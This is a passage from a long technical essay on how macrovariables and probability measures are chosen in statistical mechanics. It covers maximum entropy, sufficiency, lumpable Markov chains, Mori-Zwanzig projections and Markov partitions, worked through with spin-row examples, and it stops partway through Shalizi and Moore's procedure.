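The idea of the proof is to compare each θ with a fixed value θ₀. Let g_θ(x) = ln [p(x | θ) / p(x | θ₀)]. Because the observations are independent, the evidence for θ over θ₀ is the sum of g_θ(xᵢ), and a sufficient statistic must determine this sum for every θ. If more than d of the functions g_θ were linearly independent of one another and of the constants, then for large samples their sums could vary in more than d independent directions, and d smooth functions of the data couldn't determine them all. So every g_θ is a constant plus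 a linear combination of at most d functions T₁, ..., T_d, which gives p(x | θ) the exponential form.

The theorem requires that the range of x not depend on the parameter. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest observation is sufficient for any n, but the family is not exponential. Without continuity, the theorem would fail trivially, because we could store all the observations in one number by interleaving their digits. When these conditions hold and the family isn't exponential, the summary has to lengthen as the data accumulate, as *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains. For the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, the shortest adequate summary is the whole sorted list of observations.

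If the summary must be short, the theorem excludes some measures, such as the Cauchy family, but it excludes almost no choice of T, because nearly every T has its own exponential families. Porta Mana (2017) points out in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* that the theorem also leaves the reference distribution and the prior probabilities of λ undetermined. John Wentworth later generalised the theorem to data that are not independent.

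### Two unknown biases in the row of spins

Suppose each of the 1,000 spins is independently up with the same unknown probability θ. A microstate with n up-spins has probability θⁿ(1 − θ)^(1000−n). This is proportional to e^(λM), where M = 2n − 1000 is the total magnetisation and λ = ½ ln [θ/(1 − θ)]. Total magnetisation is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic for θ.

In a second model, spins at odd-numbered sites are up with probability θ and spins at even-numbered sites with probability 1 − θ. The staggered magnetisation replaces M in the formula and so becomes the minimal sufficient statistic. The spins no longer share one distribution, but the 500 pairs of neighbours do, so the theorem's conditions on the data still hold if we treat each pair as one observation.

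If all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, each spin is up with probability one half in both models. Someone who recorded a single spin from each of many separately prepared rows couldn't tell the models apart. Pairs of spins do differ, because two neighbours agree with probability 2/3 in the first model and 1/3 in the second. Predictions for the next spin, at site 1,001, can differ much more:

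| First 1,000 spins | Chance that the next is up, ordinary bias | Chance that the next is up, staggered bias |
|---|---|---|
| All up | 99.9% | 50% |
| Alternating, starting with up | 50% | 99.9% |

Under the first model, a perfectly alternating row of any even length leaves the prediction for the next spin at 50 per cent, because only the number of up-spins counts. Porta Mana regards this as a serious defect of basing maximum entropy on sufficiency. If a model assumes that T is sufficient, the average of any other function doesn't affect predictions until someone discards the model.

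Porta Mana instead derives maximum entropy as an approximation to a broader model, which assigns prior probabilities to every possible table of long-run frequencies. Averages of new functions then do change the predictions. But the sufficient statistic in the broader model is the full table of observed frequencies. T is only the part of that table that someone happened to report, so it has no special status here.

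Physics can supply a reason for choosing T that is independent of the two rules. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) gives an argument that goes back to Boltzmann. Suppose a small system and its large environment together have a fixed total of some additive quantity T, and all their joint microstates are equally likely. The probability of a system microstate x is then proportional to the number of environment microstates that have the rest of the total. The logarithm of that number is nearly linear in T(x), because T(x) is a tiny part of the total, and this gives the exponential formula.

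For example, suppose that exactly 900,000 of a million spins are up and that all such arrangements are equally likely. In a subset of 1,000 spins, changing one from down to up multiplies the probability of the subset's microstate by 9.00 if about 900 of the 1,000 are up, and by 9.04 if about 500 are. The exponential formula always gives a factor of 9. If the preparation had fixed the staggered total instead, the same calculation would give the staggered distribution. The choice of T depends on which total is fixed, and someone has to learn that from how the spins were prepared or how they interact.

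### Jaynes on the experimenter's variables

Jaynes acknowledged the dependence on T in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), where he wrote that thermodynamics has no notion of the entropy of a physical system, only of a system described by chosen variables. For the same crystal of Rochelle salt, the entropy is a function of temperature and pressure in some experiments and of temperature, strain and electric polarisation in others. Jaynes nevertheless dismissed Gibbs's averaging over cells as artificial, arguing that the averaged and unaveraged distributions make the same predictions for macroscopic quantities.

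Jaynes starts with the maximum entropy distribution for the measured variables and, instead of averaging it, lets it evolve while the system exchanges no heat. The distribution's entropy stays constant. After the system has settled, the experimenter measures the variables again and finds the new maximum entropy distribution. If the evolved distribution gives the correct new values, it is one of the candidates in this second maximisation, so the new entropy is at least as large as the old.

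Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, illustrates the role of the variables with two imaginary kinds of argon, A1 and A2, identical except that only A2 dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered element. A partition separates half a mole of A1 from half a mole of A2. Removing it mixes the gases, but no current instrument would register a change, so today's physicists would correctly assign no increase in entropy.

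After the discovery of whifnium, a physicist can make a piston that lets A2 through and blocks A1. A1 does work as it expands against this piston. A second piston, made of whafnium, lets only A1 through and extracts an equal amount of work from A2. At 300 kelvin the two pistons yield about 1,730 joules, which is the temperature times the entropy increase R ln 2 that physicists assign to the mixing of different gases (R is the gas constant). An observer who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon sees heat turn entirely into work while the gas returns to the same temperature, pressure and energy, which appears to violate the second law. Jaynes recommends looking for an unobserved macrovariable whenever this happens. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also interprets the entropy of mixing as information and relates it to extractable work.

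### What a failed prediction can select

This advice amounts to keeping the current macrovariables T while experiments are reproducible and agree with the predictions, and adding another when they don't. An experiment can count against a choice of T, whereas maximum entropy returns T as a sufficient statistic whatever the choice. In the spin row, a perfectly alternating arrangement is about 10²⁹⁹ times more probable under the staggered bias than under the ordinary one, which is enough to decide between the two models for anyone who gave both a reasonable prior probability.

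But a failure doesn't identify the missing variable. Suppose neighbouring spins disagree 82 per cent of the time. The staggered magnetisation can account for this if θ is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. So can the number of neighbouring pairs that disagree, used as the only macrovariable with a uniform reference measure. Spins ten sites apart agree 82 per cent of the time in the staggered model and only 50.6 per cent of the time in the other, so a further experiment could separate the two explanations, but the experimenter still has to think of both.

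It can also be unclear whether to change the macrovariables or the measure. When Boltzmann corrected his equal steps of energy by a factor of √x, where x is the energy, he changed the measure. He could instead have kept the equal weights and added ln x as a second macrovariable. With the right average for ln x, the maximum entropy distribution is proportional to e^(−hx + ½ ln x), which equals the correct answer, √x e^(−hx). The best argument for changing the measure is that the coefficient of ln x is ½ at every temperature, so ln x adds a constraint but nothing that an experimenter can vary. This argument relies on a preference for simplicity that isn't part of the maximum entropy rule.

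Without some preference for simplicity, the revisions could continue until T specified the entire microstate. Jaynes avoids this by limiting T to quantities that experimenters observe or control, seldom more than four, and by requiring reproducible relations between them, such as an equation of state. These restrictions come from instruments and materials, and they allow more than one choice of T for the same gas. Someone who has the two pistons can leave them unused and correctly assign no entropy to the mixing of A1 and A2. The feedback therefore rules out some choices of macrovariables, but it singles one out only relative to a set of possible experiments.

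### Uffink on turning data into constraints

Jaynes's rule requires averages under the unknown distribution p, but experiments provide averages over finite samples, so researchers usually set the two equal. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this a constraint rule, finds Jaynes's justification for it unsatisfactory, and points out that other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities.

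A die shows how much depends on this step. Suppose two rolls average 5. If the distribution must have a mean of exactly 5, maximum entropy gives the next roll a 48 per cent chance of being a six. If the mean only has to lie within half a point of 5, the maximum entropy distribution has a mean of 4.5, and the chance of a six falls to 35 per cent. Both calculations use the same macrovariable and the same uniform reference measure. Porta Mana would still put the chance of a six at one in six after so little evidence.

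Caticha agrees that sample averages are not expected values, but replies that we can treat the expected value as unknown. Maximum entropy then gives the exponential family, and we estimate its parameter λ from the data using Bayes's theorem. The estimate of the expected value differs from the sample average by a term that depends on the prior and shrinks as 1/n.

This corrects the treatment of small samples, but it assumes we already know which function is relevant. Anyone who has the individual observations can also calculate the average of their squares, their cubes or any other function. Caticha concedes that data alone give no reason to prefer one function to another, and that the choice has to be made case by case. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* contrasts this with thermodynamics, where experimenters usually have only a few macroscopic readings. A statistician who has every observation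 and keeps only the average of T assumes the rest of the information doesn't matter.

### Shalizi's backwards arrow

Uffink also linked the constraint rule to the dispute over whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (2004), Shalizi argued that entropy falls if the microscopic dynamics is reversible and preserves the entropy of a distribution, observers update their probabilities by Bayes's theorem, and thermodynamic entropy equals the observer's uncertainty, −∫ p ln p.

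Between measurements the entropy is constant, as Gibbs knew. Measuring a macrovariable M replaces p(x) with p(x | M), which lowers the entropy on average unless M is independent of the microstate. So the expected entropy never rises. For a row of 1,000 spins with a uniform distribution, counting the up-spins reduces the entropy from 693.1 by about 4.2 on average. Later counts reduce it further unless the observer could already predict their results.

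Jaynes's method avoids this by maximising entropy afresh after each measurement instead of conditioning on all the results. Shalizi objects that this discards the earlier measurement. M's value one step later is also a function of the present microstate, so a consistent observer should constrain it too. Extra constraints cannot raise the maximum, so the entropy again fails to rise.

To illustrate the objection with the spin row, let the dynamics flip every second spin at each step, so that the magnetisation one step later equals the present staggered magnetisation. If the average number of up-spins is 900 at the start, the maximum entropy distribution has an entropy of 325.1. After one step the average is 500, and maximising the entropy again using only this average gives the uniform distribution, with an entropy of 693.1. After another step the row has about 900 up-spins again, but the uniform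 distribution gives this outcome a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. If we keep both measurements as constraints, the entropy stays at 325.1 and the prediction is correct.

Jaynes knew of a laboratory version, the spin echo, in which spins with no net magnetisation later become strongly magnetised because of how the experimenter prepared them. He therefore limited the second law to processes that start in complete thermal equilibrium, and said that distributions should also include information about a system's past. Shalizi replies that this leaves Jaynes's followers with no principle for deciding when to include the past. Ignoring it may be a good approximation if the dynamics mixes the microstates thoroughly, but maximum entropy was meant to avoid depending on such properties of the dynamics.

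Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*, answer Shalizi by updating the distribution for earlier times as well as for the present. They replace the updated entropy with the cross entropy, −∫ p_m ln p, where p is the distribution before the measurement and p_m the one after it. In one simulation of a particle on a spring in contact with a heat bath, an unlikely position reading made the final entropy 1.61 lower than the initial entropy. The cross entropy rose by 0.46, more than offsetting a generalised heat flow of −0.40, as their law requires. But the cross entropy of a closed system stays constant, so it doesn't reproduce the rise in entropy when an isolated gas expands.

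Shalizi prefers to drop the third assumption and return to Boltzmann's entropy, which he and Cristopher Moore had used in 2003. Observers can then learn as much as they like without lowering the entropy of a gas. But the entropy still depends on the partition. Suppose the row of spins has 900 up, equally divided between odd and even sites. Under the partition by total magnetisation, its entropy rises from 321.9 to 689.5 when every second spin flips, and returns to 321.9 when the same spins flip again. Under the partition by total and staggered magnetisation together, it stays at 319.4.

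## 1960 to the 1990s: when the dynamics fixes the macrovariables for every measure

Someone who knows the present temperature of a cup of tea and of the room can predict how the tea will cool without knowing how hot it was an hour ago. A macrovariable is Markovian if, as in this example, its past values don't improve predictions made from its present value. Whether a macrovariable is Markovian depends on how the microstates move, so the property gives us a test for macrovariables that maximum entropy does not provide. The result can also depend on the probability measure, but for some macrovariables it is the same for every measure.

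### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain jumps at random between states. The probability p(i, j) of jumping from state i to state j in one step does not depend on the states the chain visited before i. If we group the states into macrostates and record only the macrostate at each step, the record may not be Markovian, because earlier macrostates can provide information about which state the chain is in now. *Hidden Markov processes in the context of symbolic dynamics* (2009) traces the problem to Burke and Rosenblatt, who solved a special case in 1958. The standard terms come from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell (1976), first published in 1960.

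A partition is strongly lumpable if its macrostates form a Markov chain for every starting measure. This is true exactly when, for any two macrostates A and B, the total

Σ p(i, j), summed over all states j in B,

is the same for every state i in A. Someone who knows that the chain is in A then gains nothing by learning the exact state. A partition is weakly lumpable if its macrostates form a Markov chain for at least one starting measure.

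The partition that puts all the states into a single macrostate always meets the condition, and so does the partition that gives each state its own macrostate. Grimmett and Holmes call both trivial in *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025).

### A partition that needs the right weights

Kemeny and Snell illustrate weak lumpability with a chain of three states:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
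|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| State 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Let the macrostates be {1} and {2, 3}. The chain cannot jump from state 2 to state 1, but it jumps from state 3 to state 1 with probability 7/8. The partition is therefore not strongly lumpable. If we know only that the chain is in {2, 3}, we need the relative probabilities of states 2 and 3 to predict the next macrostate.

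Suppose the odds of state 2 to state 3 are 1:2. The chain then moves to state 1 with probability (1/3) × 0 + (2/3) × 7/8 = 7/12. It lands in state 2 with probability (1/3) × 1/6 + (2/3) × 1/8 = 5/36 and in state 3 with probability (1/3) × 5/6 = 10/36, so if it stays in {2, 3}, the odds are again 1:2. A chain that arrives from state 1 also lands in states 2 and 3 with odds of 1:2. The odds are therefore the same whatever the earlier macrostates were, so the macrostates form a Markov chain.

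Other odds don't work. If the chain starts in state 3 and is still in {2, 3} after one step, it must be in state 2, so it cannot move to state 1 next. If it is still in {2, 3} after two steps, the odds are 1:5 and the chance of moving to state 1 is 35/48, or 73 per cent. An observer who sees only the macrostates would have to count the steps to work out this chance.

More generally, let w be the probability of state 2, given that the chain is in {2, 3}. If the chain stays there for another step, the new probability is

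w′ = (1 + w/3) / (1 + 7w).

Setting w′ = w gives 21w² + 2w − 3 = 0, whose only positive solution is w = 1/3. The slope of the formula there is −0.6, so a small deviation from the right odds shrinks by about 40 per cent with each step in {2, 3}. It vanishes once the chain passes through state 1.

Let G and F be the two rules from the first section. G takes a partition and returns a measure that doesn't change with time and makes the macrostates Markovian, if there is one. F takes a measure and returns the non-trivial partition that is Markovian under it. For the partition into {1} and {2, 3}, G returns the probabilities 7/16, 3/16 and 6/16 for states 1, 2 and 3, which gives states 2 and 3 the required odds.

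To apply F, we have to check the other partitions. Kemeny and Snell prove a theorem about regular chains, meaning chains that can reach every state in some fixed number of steps from any start. If any starting measure makes the macrostates of a regular chain Markovian, its stationary measure does too, with the same transition probabilities. Each partition therefore needs only one check:

- For {2} and {1, 3}, the chance of moving from {1, 3} to state 2 is 5/26 on average, but 1/8 if the chain has just come from state 2.
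- For {3} and {1, 2}, the chance of moving from {1, 2} to state 3 is 3/5 on average, but 13/24 if the chain has just come from state 3.

Both partitions fail, so F returns {1} and {2, 3}. This partition and its measure are a self-consistent pair. The circularity isn't degenerate, because the test rejects the other two partitions and all other odds. Maximum entropy, by contrast, accepted even the number of up-spins at prime-numbered sites as a macrovariable. The difference comes from the table of jump probabilities, which is neither a partition nor a measure.

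### When the measure stops mattering

Kemeny and Snell distinguish two reasons why the past can be useless for prediction. With a strongly lumpable partition, even knowing the exact state would not improve the forecast. In the three-state chain, knowing the exact state would improve it, but the past gives no information about that state.

Reversing a chain in time swaps these reasons. If we reverse the three-state chain, starting from its stationary measure, the probability of jumping to state 1 is 7/12 from both state 2 and state 3. The same partition is now strongly lumpable, so it is Markovian for every starting measure of the reversed chain.

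*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) gives an example with a deck of cards. If each shuffle moves a randomly chosen card to the top, the next top card is equally likely to be any of the 52, regardless of the deck's order. The reverse shuffle moves the top card to a random position. The top card is still Markovian if the deck starts in a uniformly random order. But if an observer knows the starting order, the next top card is the current second card with probability 51/52, and earlier top cards help to predict later ones.

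A chain is reversible if its stationary measure π satisfies π(i) p(i, j) = π(j) p(j, i) for all states i and j, so jumps from i to j are as frequent as jumps from j to i. Kemeny and Snell prove that for a regular reversible chain, weak lumpability implies strong lumpability. A partition that is Markovian for one measure is therefore Markovian for every measure. Physicists commonly use reversible chains to model systems in thermal equilibrium, so for those models the dynamics alone determines which partitions are Markovian.

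### Two local rules for the row of spins

Suppose that at each step we choose one of the 999 neighbouring pairs in the row of 1,000 spins at random and swap its two spins. Like the fixed sequence of swaps in the section on Boltzmann and Gibbs, this conserves total magnetisation. Physicists call such swapping Kawasaki dynamics when the probability of a swap depends on the energy. *Metastable Hierarchy in Abstract Low-Temperature Lattice Models* (2025) explains that every arrangement is reachable from every other only if the number of up-spins is fixed.

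Under another rule, we again choose a neighbouring pair at random, but flip both spins if they point the same way and leave them alone if they don't. Two up-spins become two down-spins, or the reverse, so total magnetisation changes. But every neighbouring pair has one spin at an odd site and one at an even site, so the number of up-spins at odd sites minus the number at even sites stays the same. That difference fixes the staggered magnetisation, so the staggered magnetisation is conserved.

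In *Quantum Scaling Approach to Nonequilibrium Models*, Hanney and Stinchcombe study both rules for particles on a line, where an up-spin is a particle and a down-spin is an empty site. Swaps make particles hop, and pair flips create or remove two neighbouring particles together. They point out that flipping every second spin turns one process into the other. *Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Commutant Algebras* (2021) extends the conservation law for pair flips to any lattice whose sites divide into two groups so that neighbours are always in opposite groups.

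| | Neighbours swap | Aligned neighbours flip together |
|---|---|---|
| Total magnetisation | Conserved | Decays by a factor of e in about 250 steps |
| Staggered magnetisation | Decays by a factor of e in about 250 steps | Conserved |
| Row that starts all up | Never changes | Wanders among 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ arrangements |
| Row that starts alternating | Wanders among 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ arrangements | Never changes |

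The number of arrangements in the table is C(1000, 500), whose logarithm is the 689.5 given in the first section. The Boltzmann entropy for the conserved variable is therefore the logarithm of the number of microstates the row can reach.

Both rules act on two neighbouring spins at a time, so a preference for local interactions doesn't favour either variable. Under both rules, repeating a move undoes it, so the row jumps from any microstate x to any microstate y with the same probability as from y to x. Both rules therefore preserve the uniform measure. A physicist who knows which rule the spins obey can choose between total and staggered magnetisation, but knowing only that the dynamics is local and the measure uniform is not enough.

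Changing the measure cannot make up for choosing the wrong variable. Two rows with 500 up-spins can have the same staggered magnetisation but different probabilities that the next swap will change it. If all the up-spins are in the left half, only one pair of neighbours has opposite spins, and the probability is 0.1 per cent. If the row repeats the pattern up, up, down, down, the probability is 50 per cent. Staggered magnetisation is therefore not strongly lumpable here. Since swapping is reversible, and regular among the rows with 500 up-spins, Kemeny and Snell's theorem implies that no starting measure on those rows makes staggered magnetisation Markovian.

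A local rule can conserve something more complicated than a magnetisation. Thomas, Menon and Dhar, in *Numerical Diagonalisation Study of the Trimer Deposition-Evaporation Model in One Dimension*, examine a model in which three aligned neighbours flip together. If we repeatedly delete three aligned neighbours until none remain, the leftover string of spins never changes under the dynamics, and each possible string labels a separate set of mutually reachable microstates. A row of 1,000 spins has about 2 × 10²⁰⁹ such sets, compared with 1,001 values of the total magnetisation. The dynamics still determines a partition for every measure, but the partition has too many sets to serve as a short description.

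### Why a conserved quantity works for every starting measure

Let X₀ be the initial microstate, X_t the microstate after t steps, and C a conserved quantity, so that C(X_t) = C(X₀). Suppose that within each macrostate C = c, the chain can reach every microstate and has no fixed rhythm, such as alternating between two groups of microstates. As Grimmett and Holmes recall, such a chain approaches a unique invariant distribution regardless of where it starts. If π_c is this distribution for the macrostate c, then as t grows,

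P(X_t = y | X₀ = x) → π_c(y), with c = C(x).

The right-hand side depends on x only through C(x). For any starting measure μ, multiplying by the probability of x within the macrostate gives

P(X₀ = x, X_t = y | C = c) → μ(x | c) π_c(y).

This is a product of a function of x and a function of y, so the early and late microstates become independent given C, or in statistical terms, C screens off one from the other. Either microstate also determines C exactly. The mutual information between X₀ and X_t therefore falls to the entropy of C, a result related to John Wentworth's later Telephone Theorem.

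This can happen quickly. In a row of three spins with one up-spin, after ten random swaps the up-spin is at each site with a probability within 0.001 of 1/3, wherever it started. For the row of 1,000 spins with a uniform starting measure, the initial microstate contains 693.1 units of information. In the long run, the microstate retains only about 4.2 of those units, the entropy of the number of up-spins.

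The measure μ affects how probable each value of C is, but not whether C screens off the late state. It can also affect whether a coarser variable would do as well. If μ gives probability only to rows with exactly 500 up-spins, C is constant, so no macrovariable is needed. If μ gives every macrostate some probability, no coarser variable would do as well, because the distributions π_c for different values of c do not overlap.

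The dynamics also determines part of the measure. Under random swaps, every invariant measure gives equal weight to rows with the same number of up-spins, because each π_c is uniform. The dynamics leaves the weights of the macrostates free, just as it left free the function g that multiplied phase-space volume in the section on Boltzmann and Gibbs.

Under random swaps, the slowest pattern to decay is a smooth variation in magnetisation from one end of the row to the other, which takes about 100 million swaps to shrink by a factor of e. After a million swaps, screening off the initial state therefore still requires knowing how the magnetisation is distributed along the row, as well as its total. Local magnetisations change slowly because total magnetisation is conserved, so an excess of up-spins in one region can disappear only by moving elsewhere.

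### A deterministic system loses no information

The argument above requires random dynamics, but the classical laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, so an observer who knows X_t can run the motion backwards to recover X₀.

No coarser variable can then screen off the late state from the initial one. If two initial microstates x and x′ are both possible given C = c, they lead to different late microstates, so learning the late one shows which of the two was the initial one. X₀ and X_t are therefore dependent given C unless C determines the entire initial microstate. For a row of spins that follows a fixed, known list of swaps, the mutual information stays at 693.1 forever instead of falling to 4.2. The fall in the earlier calculation depended on treating the list of swaps as random.

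*Coarse graining via adjoint functors* (Lynch, 2023) gives a small example of coarse-graining a deterministic system. Four coins lie on a table, and a light is on if all four show the same side. At each step, someone turns over the first coin. If the light is on, it will be off at the next step. If it is off, it may or may not come on, so the light is not deterministic. With all 16 arrangements equally likely, an unlit light comes on at the next step with probability 1/7, but an unlit light that was on one step earlier is certain to come on. The light therefore isn't Markovian either, although the coins are, and the uniform measure is invariant. Recording the light's history makes it predictable again, an idea that Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore used to define macrostates.

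One remedy is to add noise from the surroundings, but the choice of noise then affects which macrovariables survive. Random swaps of spins conserve total magnetisation. If one step in a million flips a single spin instead, total magnetisation decays by a factor of e in about 500 million steps, which is still five times as long as the slowest local pattern lasts.

The other remedy is to limit the resolution at which we know the microstate. Gibbs did this when he kept the size of his regions fixed while he let the liquid stir. Limited resolution turns a deterministic system into a random one, because the points in a small region can go to many different places. But we then have to choose another partition, to define the regions, and another measure, to say how probable each point within a region is. The conserved quantities may be insensitive to the details of these choices, but the claim that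 everything else is lost depends at least partly on them.

### The projections of Zwanzig and Mori

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori found a way to write exact equations for chosen macrovariables of a deterministic system, without adding noise. Their method uses a projection, a rule that replaces any function of the microstate by its best approximation in terms of the macrovariables. Zwanzig's projection replaces a function X by its average over the present macrostate,

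(PX)(a) = E[X | A = a],

where A stands for the macrovariables. Mori's projection uses the best approximation that is linear in A, as in linear regression. Both require a measure, because one cannot take an average or fit a regression line without deciding how much weight each microstate receives.

Let L be the operator that gives the rate of change of a function, so that a function X of the initial microstate becomes e^(tL)X after time t. Let Q = 1 − P be the operator that extracts the part of a function that the projection P discards. The derivation has three steps.

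1. The rate of change of A at time t is e^(tL)LA. Since P + Q = 1, this equals e^(tL)PLA + e^(tL)QLA.
2. The derivative of e^(sL) e^((t−s)QL) with respect to s is e^(sL) PL e^((t−s)QL), because L − QL = PL. Integrating from 0 to t gives e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫ e^(sL) PL e^((t−s)QL) ds.
3. Substituting this expression into the last term of the first step gives

dA/dt = e^(tL)PLA + ∫ e^(sL) PL e^((t−s)QL) QLA ds + e^(tQL)QLA.

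The first term is the drift, the average rate of change of the macrovariables given their present values. The integral, called the memory term, depends on their earlier values. The last term is a fluctuating force, which depends on the details of the initial microstate that the macrovariables leave out. The equation is exact, so it contains the same information as the original laws of motion. Peters (2008), in *Projection-operator formalism and coarse-graining*, observes that the equation is useful because of the approximations it makes possible.

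In the three-state chain, the memory term depends on the measure. Let A be 1 in state 1 and 0 in states 2 and 3. The expected value of A one step later is 1/4 from state 1, 0 from state 2 and 7/8 from state 3. If we weight states 2 and 3 in the ratio 1:2, Zwanzig's projection replaces their two values with the weighted average, 7/12, and discards remainders of −7/12 in state 2 and 7/24 in state 3. One step later, the expected remainder is zero from state 1 and averages zero over {2, 3}, so the discarded detail does not affect later predictions of A. If we weight states 2 and 3 equally, the projected value is 7/16. The expected remainder one step later is then 7/64 from state 1 and averages 91/768 over {2, 3}, so this measure produces a memory term even though the chain and the macrovariable are unchanged.

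Peters argues that conditional averages need an invariant measure, and uses phase-space volume, which is invariant by Liouville's theorem. Mori's usual version uses the canonical distribution, which Peters considers suitable only near equilibrium. Once the macrovariables are chosen, Peters's method fixes the rest of the framework, including the entropy. He explicitly leaves aside which macrovariables are best, so in the notation of the first section he supplies a rule G but no rule F.

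In the philosophical analysis *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism*, te Vrugt (2021) distinguishes two probability densities in a widely used version of the method. The system's actual density ρ follows the microscopic laws. The relevant density ρ̄ gives the chosen macrovariables the same averages as ρ does and usually has the maximum entropy form. Jaynes's rule therefore supplies the measure that defines the projection, once someone has chosen the macrovariables.

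Physicists make two assumptions to turn the exact equation into an irreversible one. They take ρ and ρ̄ to be equal at the start, which removes the fluctuating force from the equation for averages. They also assume that the effect of earlier values fades much faster than the macrovariables change, so that the memory term depends only on the present. Together, these assumptions ensure that the entropy of ρ̄ cannot fall. Replacing ρ by ρ̄ without them allows the entropy to rise or fall.

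The assumption that memory fades is a claim about the system, and it can fail. Te Vrugt explains that one can insert any set of macrovariables into the equations, but only some sets obey a closed equation of their own. Good candidates are conserved quantities and variables that change slowly because of a broken symmetry. For a crystal, these are the densities of mass and momentum, together with slow distortions of the lattice. In a dense liquid turning into glass, physicists choose the density as a slow variable, but products of density fluctuations are also slow. The method treats these products as discarded detail, so the memory term persists, and in some models the liquid never reaches equilibrium.

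A short memory is therefore a real test of the macrovariables, but it is not enough to select them. Widder and Schilling (2026), in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, construct projections that separate fast from slow functions according to the frequencies of the dynamics, and for these the memory term is exactly zero. The line between fast and slow can be drawn at any frequency, so the absence of memory doesn't determine which frequency to choose. Widder and Schilling also point out that, for Zwanzig's projection, nobody has shown in general that the evolution of the discarded part, described by the operator e^(tQL), exists and is unique. For Mori's projection, the derivation is rigorous under mild conditions.

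### Chaotic systems that supply both a partition and a measure

For some deterministic systems, the dynamics determines suitable partitions and a measure to go with them. One example is a map of a square onto itself. At each step, we cut the square vertically into a left third and a right two-thirds. We stretch the left part to the full width, squash it to two thirds of the height, and lay it along the bottom. We stretch the right part to the full width, squash it to one third of the height, and lay it on top. Each point goes to exactly one point and comes from exactly one point, so the map is deterministic and reversible.

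Suppose we record only whether a point is in the left or the right part. If the starting points are spread evenly over the square, a third of them are on the left. Stretching spreads the points from each part evenly across the full width, so a third of each group is on the left at the next step. Each record is therefore "left" with probability 1/3 and "right" with probability 2/3, whatever the earlier records were. This makes the partition Markovian, although the underlying motion is deterministic.

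Area is not an invariant measure for this map, because the bottom two thirds of the square receive only one third of the points. As the map is repeated, the points form ever finer horizontal stripes, and their distribution approaches an invariant measure. This limit is an example of an SRB measure, named after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen, who developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s.

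The partition alone doesn't single out this measure. For every p between 0 and 1, the map has an invariant measure that is self-consistent with the partition and makes the records independent, each being "left" with probability p. The SRB measure, with p = 1/3, is special because all starting points except a set of zero area produce "left" a third of the time. Any starting distribution with a density relative to area leads to the SRB measure, however uneven the density. The result therefore still depends on area, a measure from outside the circle, but only to decide which sets are negligible.

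Sinai proved that similar partitions exist for a large class of chaotic maps called Anosov systems. At every point, nearby trajectories separate exponentially in some directions and converge exponentially in others. A Markov partition divides the space into small cells whose edges follow these directions. The map must carry edges along the contracting directions into other such edges, and the inverse map must do the same for the expanding directions. Giovanni Gallavotti, in *Chaotic hypothesis*, describes a Markov partition as a "mathematically precise version of the intuitive idea of coarse graining".

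In the 1990s Gallavotti and Eberhard Cohen proposed treating large systems of particles as if they were Anosov systems when calculating their macroscopic behaviour. If this chaotic hypothesis is correct, Markov partitions exist for such systems and the SRB measure gives their long-run statistics. According to *Nonequilibrium and irreversibility* (2013), the hypothesis also explains why models based on Markov chains resemble deterministic chaotic motion so closely. *Entropy production in nonequilibrium thermodynamics* notes that in equilibrium the SRB measure coincides with phase-space volume, the usual measure. The hypothesis also supplies a measure for systems that a constant force keeps away from equilibrium, where volume is no longer invariant.

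The partition is less definite than the measure, because the dynamics restricts the shape of the cells but does not fix their size. *Dynamical Ensembles in Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* points out that the intersections of the cells of two Markov partitions form another Markov partition, so one can make the cells as small as one likes. In the map of the square, for example, recording two successive positions instead of one gives a finer partition that is also Markovian.

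In equilibrium, cell size hardly matters, because making the cells smaller adds the same constant to every entropy. Away from equilibrium, the amount added depends on the state. *Nonequilibrium and Irreversibility* (2025) considers defining the entropy of a stationary state as the logarithm of the number of tiny cells that the system keeps visiting, but *Entropy production in nonequilibrium thermodynamics* had rejected this definition because it depends on cell size. The square shows a similar effect. If we cut it into equal halves, area is invariant, and halving the side of every cell adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the logarithm of the number of cells that contain nearly all the probability. If we cut it into unequal parts, halving the side adds only about 1.20.

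Markov partitions also do not lead directly to the macrovariables of thermodynamics. Their cells follow the directions in which trajectories separate and converge in the full phase space, and a macrostate of given energy or density contains an enormous number of these cells. To group the cells into macrostates, a physicist still has to decide which differences between them to ignore.

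## 2003: Shalizi and Moore define macrostates as the end of a process of refinement

In Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?*, an observer starts with the macrovariables their instruments can measure and revises them until they are Markovian, which depends on the system's dynamics. Shalizi and Moore were reacting to Jaynes's view that entropy is subjective, which they thought implied that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. But purely objective macrostates would have to be the same for everyone, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its total energy and volume, by its local densities, or by the number of molecules in each small cell of position and velocity.

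### From readings to causal states

The method comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and others had developed since 1989. An observer takes a sequence of readings. Two histories of readings belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might read in future:

Pr(future | history 1) = Pr(future | history 2).

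In *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, Crutchfield and Shalizi had already used causal states to repair a measure of complexity that depends on the choice of macrostates. They called the measure arbitrary because nobody had considered how to make that choice. Shalizi and Moore's procedure for choosing macrostates has four steps.

1. Choose what to observe. Each possible reading corresponds to a set of microstates, so the readings partition the phase space.
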